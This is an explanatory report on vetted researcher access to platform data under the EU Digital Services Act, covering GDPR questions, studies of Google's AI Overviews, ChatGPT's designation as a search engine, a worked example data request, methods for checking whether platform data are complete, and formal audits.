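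The delegated act generally addresses commercial and security concerns by setting conditions on researchers' access rather than refusing it. According to its preamble, commercial considerations are not an automatic ground for refusal but can justify stricter security. When a service claims that access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator considers whether the service has backed up the claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards would prevent it.

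A secure processing environment could satisfy both sides when a researcher requests a moderation threshold. She could use the exact value in her analysis and publish only its effects, such as how many harmless posts the platform removed after lowering the threshold.

If the company runs the environment, it would hold records of when researchers logged in and perhaps what they looked at, so it might learn about an embarrassing finding before publication. An applicant who worries about this can propose an environment run by a university or another outside provider. The coordinator makes the final decision and does not have to accept the arrangement the company suggests in its catalogue.

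### Personal data

Recommendation histories and reported posts are personal data, so both the service and the researchers need a legal basis under the GDPR for handling them. The European Commission states in the delegated act's preamble that Article 40(4) legally obliges the service to provide the data, and such an obligation is a valid basis under the GDPR. The service therefore can't refuse a reasoned request merely because the data concern its users.

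Researchers must name their legal basis for processing personal data in the application. They can usually rely on a task in the public interest or on legitimate interests. They need a further justification for sensitive data, such as posts that reveal someone's health or political opinions. Coimisiún na Meán also advises applicants to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and how to reduce them, even when it is unclear whether the GDPR requires one.

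Transferring personal data to researchers outside the EU requires its own legal safeguards, and the delegated act mentions such transfers as a possible reason for extending the 80-day limit. A researcher in Boston can apply on the same terms as one in Berlin but may wait longer. Asking for access through an environment hosted in the EU might avoid this, although viewing the data from Boston could itself count as a transfer.

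The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, leave most of these questions open. They have sections on moderation, advertising, recommender systems, minors and risk assessment, but none on researchers' access under Article 40. Applicants still have to work from the delegated act and the coordinators' guidance.

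The guidelines matter indirectly in two ways. First, under the guidelines, DSA regulators and data protection authorities should consult each other when a question falls under both laws. This should reduce the risk that a coordinator approves access and a data protection authority later objects, though it may also slow decisions. Second, a service that identifies a systemic risk will probably have to carry out its own data protection impact assessment, according to the guidelines. If "data" includes documents, a researcher studying that risk could try to request the assessment.

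### The burden on small teams

Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that an application for internal data is really an institutional one "with a researcher's face". Weller told her audience to expect requirements based on ISO 27001 and 27002, international standards for information security. Few research teams could meet these without help from their institution. A large university may have lawyers and security specialists who can help, but a small non-profit usually does not.

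They nevertheless defend the high standard of proof. The data can expose people's private behaviour and weaknesses in how Europe protects its elections, and they point out that citizens would be disappointed if regulators released it without strict safeguards. The argument is convincing for individual viewing histories but less so for a request limited to aggregate A/B test results, which may contain no personal data. The delegated act requires safeguards to match the sensitivity of the data, so a small team could start with a less sensitive request.

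Researchers can apply for data and funding at the same time under the delegated act. Under its preamble, applicants are asked to state whether they have funding or whether an application is "still under evaluation". Klinger and colleagues describe a stricter rule, writing that researchers must secure funding before they apply for data. They also write that funders often want to know that the data will be available before they pay, and the act does not oblige funders to support a project that may never receive its data.

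Researchers disagree somewhat about what to do in the meantime. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that poorly prepared applications waste space in a long queue, most of which is handled by one Irish regulator with limited resources. Klinger and colleagues argue that researchers should not wait for others to go first, because coordinators need strong cases to defend in court when platforms refuse to comply. Both arguments are reasons to submit a few careful applications rather than many speculative ones. Small teams could join a larger group with the necessary staff, or use the help GESIS now offers applicants.

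### Publishing and checking the results

Vetted researchers must publish their results free of charge, but they cannot share the data. Coimisiún na Meán does not allow them to give it to peer reviewers or to any researcher not named in the application. A reviewer who suspects a mistake in the analysis can read the code and the description of the data, but cannot run the code on the same records.

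The restriction protects users, since even a viewing history without a name can identify someone. It also weakens the main reason for seeking the data, to replace a company's unverifiable claims with independent evidence. If only one team can see the records, readers have to trust that team instead of the company. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that the most sensitive research may need new forms of peer review and publication.

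A second team can check a result by applying for the same data. The public overview of the first reasoned request describes the data and the conditions of access, which would make the new application easier to write. But the second team would need its own approval, and the platform might no longer hold the records by then. Researchers could make their study easier to check by naming a second group of analysts in the original application and having them repeat the main analysis independently. These analysts would have to meet the same conditions as the rest of the team.

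Applicants should also decide what they will publish before they submit the application, since the TikTok application failed partly on this point. A team could commit to releasing its code, a full description of the variables, and tables that leave out any group so small that a person could be identified. If it wants to quote users' posts, it should explain how it will stop readers from finding those users through a search engine.

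## Access to data on Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google Search shows for some queries, usually above the ordinary results. Google says more than 2 billion people see them. Researchers have studied the overviews with test queries and a browser extension, and AlgorithmWatch has applied for Google's internal data, so the overviews are a good case for comparing these methods.

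### Whether the cited pages support the summaries

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending US queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. They used a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches could not affect the results. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the queries, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The rate was 7.5% for politics and 26.6% for health. Google says it limits overviews on sensitive topics but does not publish its criteria.

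The researchers had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. They found that 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point. Most of the other unsupported claims contradicted a cited page. For example, one claim was that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the source said it would only loop around it.

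The 11.0% measures how many claims lacked support, so it can include true claims and miss false ones that repeat a page's mistake. It also includes some claims wrongly marked as unsupported, because the researchers did not collect the text of social media and video pages, and weather pages had often changed by the time their software read them. If the uncollected pages supported every claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

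However, the model may also have missed unsupported claims. The researchers checked 20 claims with each label and found that one of the 20 labeled clearly supported should have had a weaker label. The model labeled about 85% of all claims clearly supported, so even a small error rate could hide thousands of unsupported claims.

The result also depends on what counts as support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical topics and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements it could score. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims in a sample of only 74 overviews. They accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas the medical study used a different model to score statements that had their own citations. The medical study's stricter test is more relevant to someone who checks a sentence by clicking the link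 beside it.

### How overviews affect clicks

Test queries cannot show how people react to an overview. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied this with an experiment on 1,065 people in the United States, who installed an extension for the Chrome browser on their computers for two weeks. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

- 396 people used Google as usual.
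- 374 people had the overviews hidden, with the other results moved up to fill the space.
- 295 people used AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every search.

The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced an overview for about 42% of them. This is three times the rate Xu and colleagues found, probably because the queries were so different. About half of the trending queries were about sport, and many were two words long. Test queries are therefore not a reliable way to estimate how often people see overviews.

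People clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search when an overview appeared and 0.61 times when the extension hid it, so overviews reduced clicks by 38%. With overviews, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared with 54% when they were hidden. In a summary of their revised results, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%.

The evidence that overviews caused the difference is strong. When Google had no overview to show for a search, the two groups clicked at similar rates. Radsch (2026) adds in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that the effect reversed when the researchers switched the groups. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change to their search page or were unsure.

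The 38% applies only to searches with an overview. Across all searches, people clicked an average of 0.52 times with overviews and 0.64 times without them, a reduction of about 19%. The 19% figure is a better estimate of how much traffic websites lose overall.

Hiding an overview also moves the other results up the page, so the experiment cannot distinguish between people who got their answer from the overview and people who did not scroll past it. Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no measurable effect on clicks, but Google may show those for different kinds of search.

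Google has argued that AI sends websites fewer but better visits. The researchers found no support for this, since people who clicked stayed on the websites just as long with or without overviews. Participants also rated their search experience about the same. But the survey did not test whether they had found correct answers, so overviews may have benefits or harms that it did not measure.

The experiment covered American desktop users and websites of all kinds. It does not show how much traffic European news sites have lost, or what happens on phones.

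### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

In late October 2025, the first week of the vetted-access rules, AlgorithmWatch applied through the German coordinator for Google's internal data to study the risk to European media. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that the group requested data on how many people still visit websites after a search, and how many stay on Google and read the overview. AlgorithmWatch named a systemic risk to media pluralism and freedom of information, which the DSA lists among fundamental rights.

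Google's records could cover phones, every EU country and individual news sites. But traffic totals alone would not show that overviews caused a loss, because Google chooses which searches get one, and people might click less on those searches anyway. This difference was small in Agarwal and Sen's sample, where people with overviews hidden clicked an average of 0.61 times per search that would have had one and 0.66 times per search that would not. The gap could be larger for news, so an applicant should also request the results of any experiments in which Google hid overviews from some users.

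There is no public evidence that AlgorithmWatch has received the data it requested, or that the Irish coordinator, which decides on requests to Google, has refused it. On 4 September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch "is already using its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" for this investigation, but they link only to the press release in which AlgorithmWatch announced that it was requesting the data. Coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September, according to Bruns's summary of Weller's talk. Vermeulen and Lemoine therefore seem to have mistaken an application for access.

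Google's competitors may get similar data first. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* includes AI chatbots with search functions among the possible recipients, but this route is not open to researchers. According to PPC Land, the decision describes the ranking, query, click and view data field by field. An applicant for vetted access could use that description to name the fields she needs and show that Google can supply them.

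The table compares what each method can show about AI Overviews.

| Question | Test queries | Browser experiment | Google's internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the cited pages support the summary? | Yes | Only if the extension saves the text | Only if Google keeps old overviews |
| How often do users see overviews? | No | Yes, for the participants | Yes, for all users |
| Do overviews reduce clicks? | No | Yes | Yes, if Google has run suitable experiments |
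| How much Google traffic has one news site lost? | No | No, because participants make too few visits | Yes, if the records go back far enough |
| Why did Google change when overviews appear? | No | No | Possibly, from records of changes |
| Can other researchers repeat the study? | Yes | Yes, if they can recruit participants | Only with their own approval |

AlgorithmWatch's own tests illustrate the question about changes. In September 2025 it found overviews that still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor, months after he had left office. Later it saw fewer overviews on political topics. It could not tell whether Google had changed the system in response to a complaint that AlgorithmWatch and other groups had made to the German regulator, or for another reason.

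### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's latest count at the time was 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, over three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September. Both figures cover only the online search features, so they do not show how many people use ChatGPT to chat.

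The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. The law has no separate category for very large AI services, which Weller says helps explain the choice. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for reading the law functionally, so that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links.

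OpenAI must comply with the duties of a designated service by January 2027. It also plans to show advertisements in Europe, which would require it to publish a searchable record of those advertisements. Nobody has settled whether these duties cover conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web.

There are good arguments for reading the designation narrowly, as covering only search. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and the user count that justified this covers only search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking features, not its messaging service. By analogy, designating an app's search engine would not bring the rest of the app under the DSA's strictest rules. If the Commission wants to cover chat, it may have to show that chat meets one of the DSA's definitions.

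The broader reading is based on an argument raised by Vermeulen and Lemoine that chat is a "related system" of search under Article 34. They add that the designation does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. A conversation can also move between search and chat. Someone might ask for advice, have ChatGPT look up a web page, and then spend an hour discussing it.

The Snapchat comparison is weaker for mixed conversations like this, because the search results become part of the chat. But chat is harder to describe as a mere "related system" of search when the person never searches, and the broad reading would then apply rules for search engines to conversations that involve no search.

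Researchers should be able to get some data about the model under either reading. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the model's training and design affect which sources ChatGPT selects and cites. A researcher studying search answers could therefore ask for records of model changes, even if she cannot get ordinary chats. Until the Commission or a court decides the wider question, she has a stronger case if she limits her request to conversations that include a search.

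### Other chatbots

Whether the DSA's strictest rules cover a chatbot depends mostly on where people use it. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* lists Google Search and Bing as the search engines designated before ChatGPT was. The rules therefore cover AI answers within those search engines, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. They should also cover chatbots built into designated platforms, such as Grok on X and Meta AI on Instagram, as features of those platforms.

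Claude and the stand-alone Gemini app are not designated, so researchers cannot use Article 40 to request their data. The strictest rules can therefore cover one of a company's AI products but not another. Gemini and Google's AI Mode may give similar answers to a health question, but researchers can apply only for AI Mode's records.

These chatbots may still have to follow the DSA's general rules. Before ChatGPT's designation, the Commission and OpenAI already treated it as a search engine with ordinary duties. A Commission spokesman told reporters in October 2025 that large language models could fall under the DSA, but only after a "case-by-case" analysis (GDN Online). The Commission could place another chatbot in the strictest tier if its search function has 45 million monthly EU users. Until a chatbot is designated, researchers who want to study real conversations with it have to rely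 on donated logs.

### An example request for ChatGPT data

Suppose the researcher studying people in distress wants to apply for vetted access in spring 2027. She wants to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous information or fails to suggest help when it searches the web for someone showing signs of suicidal thinking. Her question falls under the DSA's systemic risks to public health, minors and mental well-being. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán would decide on the application.

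She asks first for weekly totals for each EU country: how many conversations used search, how many of those OpenAI's software flagged for suicide risk, and how many of the flagged ones included a suggestion to seek help. She also asks for a sample of 5,000 conversations that used search, with no more than one from each user:

- 2,000 that the software flagged
- 2,000 that scored just below the threshold for a flag
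- 1,000 chosen at random from the rest

If 10% of the flagged conversations in the sample contain a harmful reply, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. The second group helps her find cases that the software missed. If the software missed one case in every 1,000 unflagged conversations, a random sample of 2,000 would contain only about two. Missed cases should be more common just below the threshold. OpenAI would have to tell her how many conversations each group represents so that she could weight the results.

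For each conversation she requests these fields:

| Data | Why she needs them |
|---|---|
| Messages and replies, with names and contact details removed | To judge whether a reply was harmful in context |
| Searches that ChatGPT made and pages it cited | To see whether the harmful information came from a web page |
| Model version and any change to the system instructions | To compare replies before and after an update |
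| Risk score, threshold and any action the software took | To find missed cases and false alarms |
| Country, week, and whether OpenAI treats the user as a minor | To compare groups without identifying people |

She chooses the eight weeks from 1 February to 28 March 2027. All of them fall after OpenAI's duties begin, which avoids an argument about older data. Eight weeks should provide enough flagged conversations and may include a model update. The sample will omit conversations users have deleted, so she also asks how many flagged conversations were deleted. Choosing a future period would reduce that problem, but OpenAI would then know which weeks she planned to study and could behave differently.

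She then has to explain why she cannot use other data. Access to public data does not cover private conversations, test messages cannot show how often real users receive harmful replies, and donated logs do not include the risk scores.

Her safeguards have to be strong because the conversations reveal details about people's health and perhaps their plans to harm themselves. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats privacy and data protection as fundamental rights that systemic risks can threaten, so a careless study could cause the kind of harm the DSA is meant to reduce. The TikTok application that Goanta and Iamnitchi described failed partly because it did not provide enough evidence of security.

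She therefore proposes that an independent provider run the secure environment and that only three named researchers read the text. They would publish no quotations and no figures for groups of fewer than 20 people. Her ethics committee should also decide in advance what the team will do if a conversation suggests that someone is in danger. The team may not read the conversation until months later, and only OpenAI would be able to identify the person.

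### Objections OpenAI could raise

OpenAI could object that the request goes beyond search. Limiting the sample to conversations that used search partly answers this, but OpenAI might still offer only the reply that followed each search. The researcher needs the earlier messages to know that the person was in distress, and the later ones to see whether ChatGPT repeated dangerous advice. If she also wants conversations without any search, she should request them in a separate application, so that a dispute over them does not delay the first.

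A service cannot cite the scope of its designation as a reason for the coordinator to amend a request. OpenAI might therefore have to challenge the request in court, which could make her application a test case on the "related systems" question.

OpenAI could also adopt the narrow definition of data that Annabell found among other companies. If "data" meant only aggregated figures, the researcher might receive the weekly totals but no conversations. She would know how often OpenAI's software flagged someone, but could not check whether the flags were correct. If OpenAI says it does not store risk scores, it should have to explain how it produced its estimates of how many users are at risk.

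OpenAI may want to keep the threshold secret, as platforms do with their moderation thresholds, but the secure environment largely answers that objection.

Privacy is the most serious objection. *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Google used a similar argument against sharing search data with rivals, complaining of "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". OpenAI would have a stronger case, because a long conversation about a crisis can identify someone even without a name. Asking every user for consent would not solve the problem, because those who agreed could differ from those who refused, and a message about the study could distress people.

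The researcher can reduce the risk by having software inside the secure environment score all 5,000 conversations, while her team reads only 500 to check the scores. This exposes fewer people but makes the results depend more on the software. If the coordinator still considers the request too intrusive, the researcher could accept shorter extracts around each search and treat her estimate of harmful replies as a minimum, because some harm is visible only in the full conversation.

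## Checking whether the data handed over are complete

If OpenAI sends the researcher her 5,000 conversations, she can check that every field has a value, but she can't check whether OpenAI drew the sample correctly or lost part of it. Anyone who relies on access rights has this problem, because the company under scrutiny supplies the data. The usual remedy is to find a second record of some of the same events and compare the two.

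### Device records and seeded accounts

One such record is the log of a browser extension on a participant's device. Suppose the log lists 400 videos over two weeks, and the participant's export lists only 360 of them. The export then covers about 90% of what she watched. The researcher should check what kinds of videos the other 40 are. If they are a mixture, the service may be losing records at random. If they are all advertisements, the export leaves out a whole category, and someone who saw more advertisements would have a bigger gap. The researcher should also repeat the check with several participants, because a fault may affect only some accounts.

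A panel of users can test a company's published figures in a similar way. Facebook had published a list of the 20 web domains that reached the most people, and The Markup's *How We Investigated Facebook's Most Popular Content* (2021) compared that list with links in the feeds of its own panel. When The Markup counted unique viewers, as Facebook did, it got a similar ranking. When it counted appearances instead, many sensationalist sites ranked above mainstream news. A site that 10 people each see 50 times has fewer viewers than a site that 100 people each see once, even though it appears five times as often. Facebook's figures could therefore be accurate and still give a misleading picture of what filled people's feeds.

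Researchers can also seed an account, which means carrying out known actions and then looking for them in the data. *How to Drill Into Silos* (Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas, 2024) sets out a procedure in which the researcher opens an account under a pseudonym, uses it as realistically as possible for a fixed period, and then requests its data. Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas used this procedure to build a public dataset from two users' data at Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and LinkedIn. To test completeness, the researcher also needs her own log of every search, like and message. If 300 logged actions all appear in the reply, the rule of three suggests that the company omits no more than about 1% of such actions.

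Seeding works well for checking data about what the tester did, but poorly for checking what the company inferred about her, because she does not know what that data should contain. Companies may also detect the test account and close it, or forbid pseudonyms in their terms. Leschke and colleagues recommend checking those terms first and sometimes using researchers' real details.

### Facebook's missing users

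Comparing two sources from the same company exposed the best-known fault in a research dataset. Facebook, now Meta, had given academics data on views, clicks and shares of links through Social Science One, a research consortium. In September 2021 the company admitted that the US data left out the roughly half of US users whose political leanings it could not detect.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that a dataset Facebook had given researchers did not match the company's public report on its most popular posts, according to *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021). By then researchers had used the data for two years, and some said the error put doctorates at risk. At least 110 researchers had received the data, according to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation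 Researchers Flawed Data*.

The damage varied between studies. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner added a warning to their published paper that its results described only the half of Facebook users who had political scores. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) reran their analysis on corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. The estimated share of clicks that went to fake news in December 2018 fell from 10% to 7%, so the error had made Facebook look worse than it was.

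Their main conclusion, which still held, was about a restriction that Facebook had disclosed. To protect privacy, the dataset included only links shared publicly at least 100 times. Fake news is more likely than other content to reach that threshold. In a representative sample from the measurement company Nielsen, only 2.5% of clicks went to fake news. The disclosed restriction therefore distorted the estimate of fake news's share of clicks more than the hidden error did.

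The threshold also had an effect that took longer to find. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* compared monthly figures for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and found nearly identical trends, although the countries' politics and media differed greatly. Changes to Facebook's ranking had probably altered, in all the countries at once, how many links reached 100 shares. Suspiciously similar results can therefore be as strong a sign of incomplete data as a gap.

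### Missing videos and wrong counts on TikTok

Researchers can also check data from a GDPR route against data from a DSA route. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025) did this in *TikTok's Research API* for AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates algorithms. They had about 260,000 TikTok links from donated exports and requested details of each post from TikTok's research interface. It returned nothing for 70,239 posts. They then scraped TikTok to see which posts were still public, and repeated their requests.

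| What the researchers found | Share of the 70,239 posts |
|---|---|
| Deleted, private or visible only to friends | 36% |
| Retrieved after further attempts | 18% |
| Public but unavailable: mostly advertisements and posts by Canadian creators | About 25% |
| Public but unavailable, with no known reason | 21% |

The second row came from a fault that researchers could easily have mistaken for deletion. The interface accepts up to 100 video ID numbers per request, and when a batch included deleted videos, the interface sometimes left out public ones as well. Requesting videos again, in new batches or one at a time, recovered some of the missing ones.

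About one in eight of all donated posts were still public but unavailable through the interface. A study relying on the interface would have missed almost 10,000 advertisements and a statement by TikTok's chief executive with over 30 million views. TikTok disclosed in its documentation that it excluded Canadian creators, but the researchers found no explanation for many other gaps. In a second test, they looked up ten videos from each of 339 creators who had appeared in the German feed. All ten were available for 69.3% of the creators and none for 1.5%, including the British newspaper The Sun.

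Researchers can also look up posts that test accounts have seen, such as the accounts that tracked election posts on Instagram and TikTok. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, found that researchers could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts their accounts had seen. For Instagram, the share was about half because of Meta's minimum follower count, then 25,000. Meta lowered the minimum to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The newest minimum would exclude 2.47% of the same Instagram posts.

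Even when a post is included in the data, some of its fields can be missing. For one Instagram post, Bekavac and Mayer counted 236 fields in the data sent to the browser and 100 in Meta's research interface. Meta does not document the missing fields, so the researchers had to guess their meaning from their names. Some appeared to record content warnings or limits on sharing.

Wrong values are harder to notice than missing posts. *Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) describes an example from before the 2024 European elections, when Darius and his colleagues collected posts by about 400 political parties. Some numbers looked wrong when they checked by hand, so they scraped TikTok's website and found that TikTok's data interface greatly under-reported views and shares. TikTok had fixed the error by July 2024. Darius advised researchers who had used the interface between March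 and July to consider collecting their data again.

In *Beyond the margin of error*, Pearson, Silver and colleagues (2025) confirmed the fault with two teams that used separate access accounts, one studying tobacco and the other elections. View counts were often too low by a factor of a hundred or more. If every count had been wrong by the same factor, a ranking of parties by views would still have been correct, but a comparison with another platform would not. In *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, Bai and Gu (January 2026) still reported systematic inconsistencies between data from the interface and data collected manually.

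### When a mismatch does not mean missing data

A comparison is useful only if both sources should contain the same items. For *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) sent identical hashtag and keyword searches to TikTok's research interface and to Apify, a commercial scraper, in August 2025. The two sets of results had no videos in common. The interface normally returned the newest videos first, and its results for the popular keyword "fyp" covered just six minutes. Apify collected what TikTok chose to show on its search pages, a small number of popular videos spread over several years. Samples this different would rarely overlap even if the interface were complete.

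Conclusions drawn from either source still need caution, since Apify's videos had far more views and likes. Jeon and colleagues also found an undocumented problem with the interface's "random" setting, which returned only about 10% of the videos they aimed for. In a later test, it stopped after the first page of results. They could not check whether the selection was random because they had no full list of TikTok's videos.

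Looking up known videos is therefore a better test of completeness than comparing searches. Researchers may also be able to list nearly every video posted in a short period. *The Tone of Awareness* (2026) cites a team that worked out how TikTok numbers its videos and could retrieve nearly all activity at a given time. The team estimated that people post 269 million videos a day, or about 3,100 a second. Collecting two months of them would be impractical, but a few seconds' worth would be enough to test the interface.

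### Gaps over time and repeated requests

Counting records by day and by type is a quick first check. *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024) reported that the API returned at most 65% of the requested videos and that the data had an unexplained gap in 2018. Coelho, Barthelemess and Geissler (2024), in *Issues with the TikTok Research API and its effect on researchers*, reported that server errors made some past periods difficult or impossible to study. Someone comparing posts before and after an event could mistake such a gap for a loss of public interest.

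Repeating a request helps to distinguish temporary faults from lasting exclusions. AI Forensics checked ten missing TikTok videos every day for a month and found that most stayed unavailable, which makes a brief outage an unlikely explanation. A later reply can also reveal data that an earlier one left out, as Hase and colleagues concluded about Facebook's and X's exports. However, the company might instead have started recording something new between the two replies. Requesting data for the same past period again helps to rule that out.

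Some records can be expected to disappear between requests, because users delete posts and platforms remove them. Popular posts disappear too. At each of Bekavac and Mayer's three checks, 32% to 42% of the TikTok posts that had disappeared had been played more than 100,000 times.

Platforms' rules make completeness harder to check. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, and Meta sends researchers lists of posts to delete. Researchers should therefore save daily totals for each type of post before refreshing, along with the exact query, settings and error messages. Keeping totals without the posts should usually be compatible with a duty to delete.

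### The dispute over Meta's 2020 election study

Even complete data can mislead if the company changes its system during a study. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment conducted with Meta around the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, some Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. People with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content, and the researchers concluded that algorithms may not be the root cause of growing polarization.

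During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithmic feed, intended to reduce misinformation after the election. The paper did not report them. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues identified the problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), using public accounts of the changes and Meta's separate dataset of links. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

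This probably affects the size of the result more than its direction. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% throughout, the difference without them would have been about 22% (1 − 0.591/0.76). This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment. A better test would compare the two feeds before the changes and again after them.

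*Science* published an editorial about the concerns, but the journal's editor in chief said no correction was warranted. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions (both statements are from a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*). If so, the researchers had information that did not reach the paper's readers.

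More recent work supports the critics' main point. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) analysed 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022 and found sharp shifts in how Facebook amplified news, some of which coincided with the break-glass changes. But they used the same Meta dataset as Bagchi and colleagues, so a fault in the data could affect both studies.

The age of the data is now another problem. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by largely the same team as the disputed study, found that exposure was concentrated and had no effect on attitudes. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, points out that Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the US in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin,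 Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably". Anyone using experimental data from a platform should ask for a dated list of changes made to the system during the study and since.

### Error, legitimate withholding or concealment

A missing record looks the same whether the company lost it, lawfully withheld it or wanted to hide it. The pattern of missing records, and the company's response when someone points them out, can help show which explanation is right.

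| Evidence | Error | Legitimate withholding | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is missing | Data with no common theme, some of it favourable to the company | Exactly what a stated rule covers | Mainly data that would embarrass the company |
| Response to a complaint | The company finds the cause, corrects the data and warns other users | It names the rule and legal ground, and lets a regulator check them | It denies holding data that other evidence shows it has, or keeps changing its explanation |
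| Internal records | Bug reports, or a mistake in the code | A documented decision that applies to everyone | Instructions to remove or disguise particular data |

The Facebook case looks like an error, because omitting the users made the company look worse and it corrected the data after Giglietto reported the discrepancy. TikTok's gaps seem to have several causes. The batch fault was probably an error, while the Canadian exclusion was a published rule, though publishing a rule does not make it lawful. The unexplained gaps included videos by Taylor Swift, which TikTok had no obvious reason to hide, so an error or an undisclosed rule is more likely than concealment. TikTok would have to explain those gaps to settle the matter.

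Companies could make many of these cases easier to judge by giving a reason for each missing item. TikTok's interface did not distinguish deleted posts from private or excluded ones. Meta's public report on popular content, the *Widely Viewed Content Report*, does a little better. According to its list of corrections, it now indicates whether Facebook or the user made an item unavailable.

Proving concealment usually takes internal evidence, because outside comparisons can show that data are missing but seldom whether the company withheld them on purpose. A researcher who suspects concealment should save the original files, ask the company in writing whether it holds the missing data, and give the files and the correspondence to the regulator.

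### Omissions that outsiders cannot detect

Comparing the data with other sources cannot reveal every omission. Suppose a ride-hailing company gives each driver a secret reliability score and leaves it out of every reply to an access request. Drivers' phones never receive the score, a seeded account would not reveal it, and repeating the request would produce the same incomplete file. If the score affects which jobs drivers get, those who pool their data might notice unequal treatment, but they could not tell whether a score, a rule or a manager caused it. If the company has not used the score yet, they would have no effect to notice.

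Comparing two sources also fails when both have the same fault. Giglietto found Facebook's error because the public report included users missing from the research dataset. If Facebook had produced both from the same incomplete data, the figures would have matched.

A company could also recognise test accounts and answer their requests more fully than other people's. Checks on real participants' devices reduce that risk, but they cover only what reached the device. The researcher has no outside record to compare with OpenAI's risk scores. She can check whether the totals add up and whether the flagged conversations fit the stated threshold, but if OpenAI had removed the worst conversations before drawing the sample and adjusted the totals to match, she could not tell from the data.

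## How data access compares with formal audits

A formal audit is an examination against set criteria by an auditor whom the company or the law lets inside. Its main attraction is that the auditor can check the company's own systems. An auditor inside OpenAI, for example, could run the researcher's query there and see whether anyone had removed the worst conversations before drawing the researcher's sample. The DSA requires every designated service to undergo a formal audit each year. Some AI companies also voluntarily let outside evaluators in, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself.

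### Yearly audits under Article 37

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each designated service chooses and pays its own auditor. To limit the pressure this creates, the article excludes firms that have recently sold the service other work on the same subjects, bars any firm from auditing the service for more than ten years in a row, and bans fees that depend on the result. The service must give the auditor all relevant data, allow visits to its premises and answer questions.

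The auditor reaches a conclusion on each obligation and then gives an overall opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the service has a month to set out what it will change. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative. The Commission receives the full audit report, but the service can remove confidential information from the public version.

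Auditors in the first round worked to ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial information. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) lists the standard's techniques: inspecting documents or code, watching staff carry out a procedure, questioning people, confirming facts with third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. These techniques are better suited to an invoice approval process, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, than to a recommender system, which keeps retraining on new data.

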